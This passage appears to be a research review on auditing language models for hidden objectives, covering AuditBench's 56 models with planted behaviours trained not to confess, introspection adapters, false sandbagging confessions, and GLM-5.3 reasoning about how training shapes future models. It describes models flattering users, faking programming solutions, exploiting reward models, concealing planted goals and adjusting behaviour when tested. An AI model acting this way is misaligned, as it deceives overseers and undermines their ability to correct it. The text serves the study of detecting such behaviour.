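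Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator instead of the teams, and 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Many then admitted it when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess. The investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was planted, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

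Ordinary conversation succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool succeeded in 58.0%. With that tool, another model wrote the openings of many texts, and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. A related tool made the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The users it invented often said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how it treated people from different companies. Switching a model's role may therefore reveal things it has learned to withhold.

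Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Models trained on documents also confessed more readily, but the documents had described the behaviour in words, so some of these models may have been repeating what they had read rather than reporting on themselves.

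### Training a model to confess

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in several hundred copies of a model, then trained a single add-on, called an adapter, that made each copy describe the behaviour it had learned. They could then attach the same adapter to copies they had not used to train it. On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be small.

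The adapter could also detect harmful behaviour unlike any in its training. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests when they were encrypted, but otherwise behaved normally. A program that summarised the adapter's answers into five guesses identified the models' compliance with harmful requests 57.8% of the time, though the answers never mentioned the encryption.

The results were weaker for a copy of the model that had learned to exploit reward models. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the adapter and two without the adapter. But it never stated the objective behind all of them, which was to get high scores from reward models. Similarly, a robot might report that it carries cups over laptops, phones and cameras, but not that its objective depends only on path length. Its reports would be true, but the teacher might correct the three cases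 one by one and leave the objective unchanged.

### False alarms

A model trained to report its own behaviours may report ones it does not have. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter has a high false-positive rate. When they attached it to a model without the planted behaviours, the model tended to falsely report behaviours from the adapter's training. They measured this most clearly for sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test. With the adapter, two models that did sandbag reported sandbagging-like behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, while AuditBench models that did not sandbag reported it in 15.8% of theirs.

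These rates make a single confession weak evidence. Suppose one model in ten sandbags. Among 1,000 answers from randomly chosen models, about 33 would be true confessions (33.0% of 100) and about 142 would be false ones (15.8% of 900), so only about 19% of the confessions would be true. It would be more informative to ask a model many questions and compare its confession rate with that of models known not to sandbag than to count any confession as a finding.

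Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar problem when they altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The altered models often confessed to misconduct they had not committed. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms directly. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and an investigator who identifies it in one guess and misses it in nine others still gets full marks. Some of those nine guesses may describe real quirks of the original model. To estimate how often a measure gives false alarms, a benchmark would need models with no planted behaviour and a penalty for wrong guesses.

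### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small part of a model's internal workings, whereas a fault from ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model. Real divergences are also often side effects. For example, training a model on ordinary customer-service conversations might make it more willing to help with harmful requests.

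Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied this case with 213 publicly available models that other people had trained for their own purposes. The researchers tested each model and the original it came from on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, and had another model score every answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. If the average score in one category rose from 1.5 in the original to 2.3 in the trained model, for example, the shift was 0.8 towards harm. They then trained adapters to describe these shifts in words.

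The adapters' reports generalised to new models and to categories left out of training. A new adapter, which processes the original model's activity separately from the changes made by later training, generally did better than the standard kind. These results suggest that models can report on changes that nobody intended. But the ground truth is less certain than with a planted objective, because it depends on the prompts and on the model that scored the answers. The adapters also report only whether a model has become safer or riskier than the original, not whether the teacher wanted the change.

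### What the learner expects testers to want

A model that can describe itself accurately may not do so for a tester if it adjusts its answers to their likely effect. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, present evidence that a model can reason in this way. While reviewing transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models. It reasoned, for example, that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the test situations did not mention training.

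In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. A model with different goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training so that training did not change those goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from training by reward, in which the model had learned to reason about how to get high scores. The transcripts are indirect evidence about self-reports, because they show the model choosing actions rather than answering questions about its objective. But a model could easily recognize a question such as "What are you trying to achieve?" as a test, and if it can consider the consequences of its actions, it can also consider how its answer would affect what happens to it.

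*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) points out that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests. This awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that following every instruction will earn the reward. A tester therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that every report is too favourable.

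### Using a report to predict behaviour

A learner's report is most useful when it is specific enough to be proved wrong. "I try to be careful with laptops" fits almost any behaviour, but reported weights let us predict which path the robot will take. Suppose a robot uses a weight of 1 for path length and 0.5 for passing a laptop, while its teacher intends 1 for both. If the short path has length 1 and passes the laptop, its total penalty is 1.5 under the robot's weights, so the robot takes a detour of length 1.4 but not one of 1.7. Under the teacher's weights the penalty is 2, so the robot should take either detour.

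| Reported weights | Prediction, detour of 1.4 | Prediction, detour of 1.7 | Matches the robot's behaviour | Matches the teacher's intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Detour | Detour | No | Yes |
| (1, 0.5) | Detour | Short path | Yes | No |
| (1, 0) | Short path | Short path | No | No |

The teacher hopes to hear the report of (1, 1), which passes the test with the shorter detour. Only the longer detour shows that it is false. The report of (1, 0.5) is accurate and shows that the learner's objective differs from the teacher's. The report of (1, 0) would correctly alert the teacher to a fault but exaggerate it.

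The experimenter should record the learner's predictions about its own behavior before running it, as with a teacher's predictions, and choose situations in which an accurate report and a repetition of the lesson would lead to different predictions. The report adds information only if its predictions are better than those another person or model makes from the lessons alone. Language models passed a test of this kind in an experiment by Binder and colleagues, which Plunkett and colleagues describe. After being trained to predict its own answers, each model did so better than other models could.

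A learner that has just described its objective may act to match the description. The experimenter should therefore test the learner in new situations in separate sessions, both before and after asking for the report, and make the tests look like ordinary work. For example, if a model reports that it never fakes solutions to programming problems, the experimenter can include an impossible problem among its usual tasks and see what it submits.
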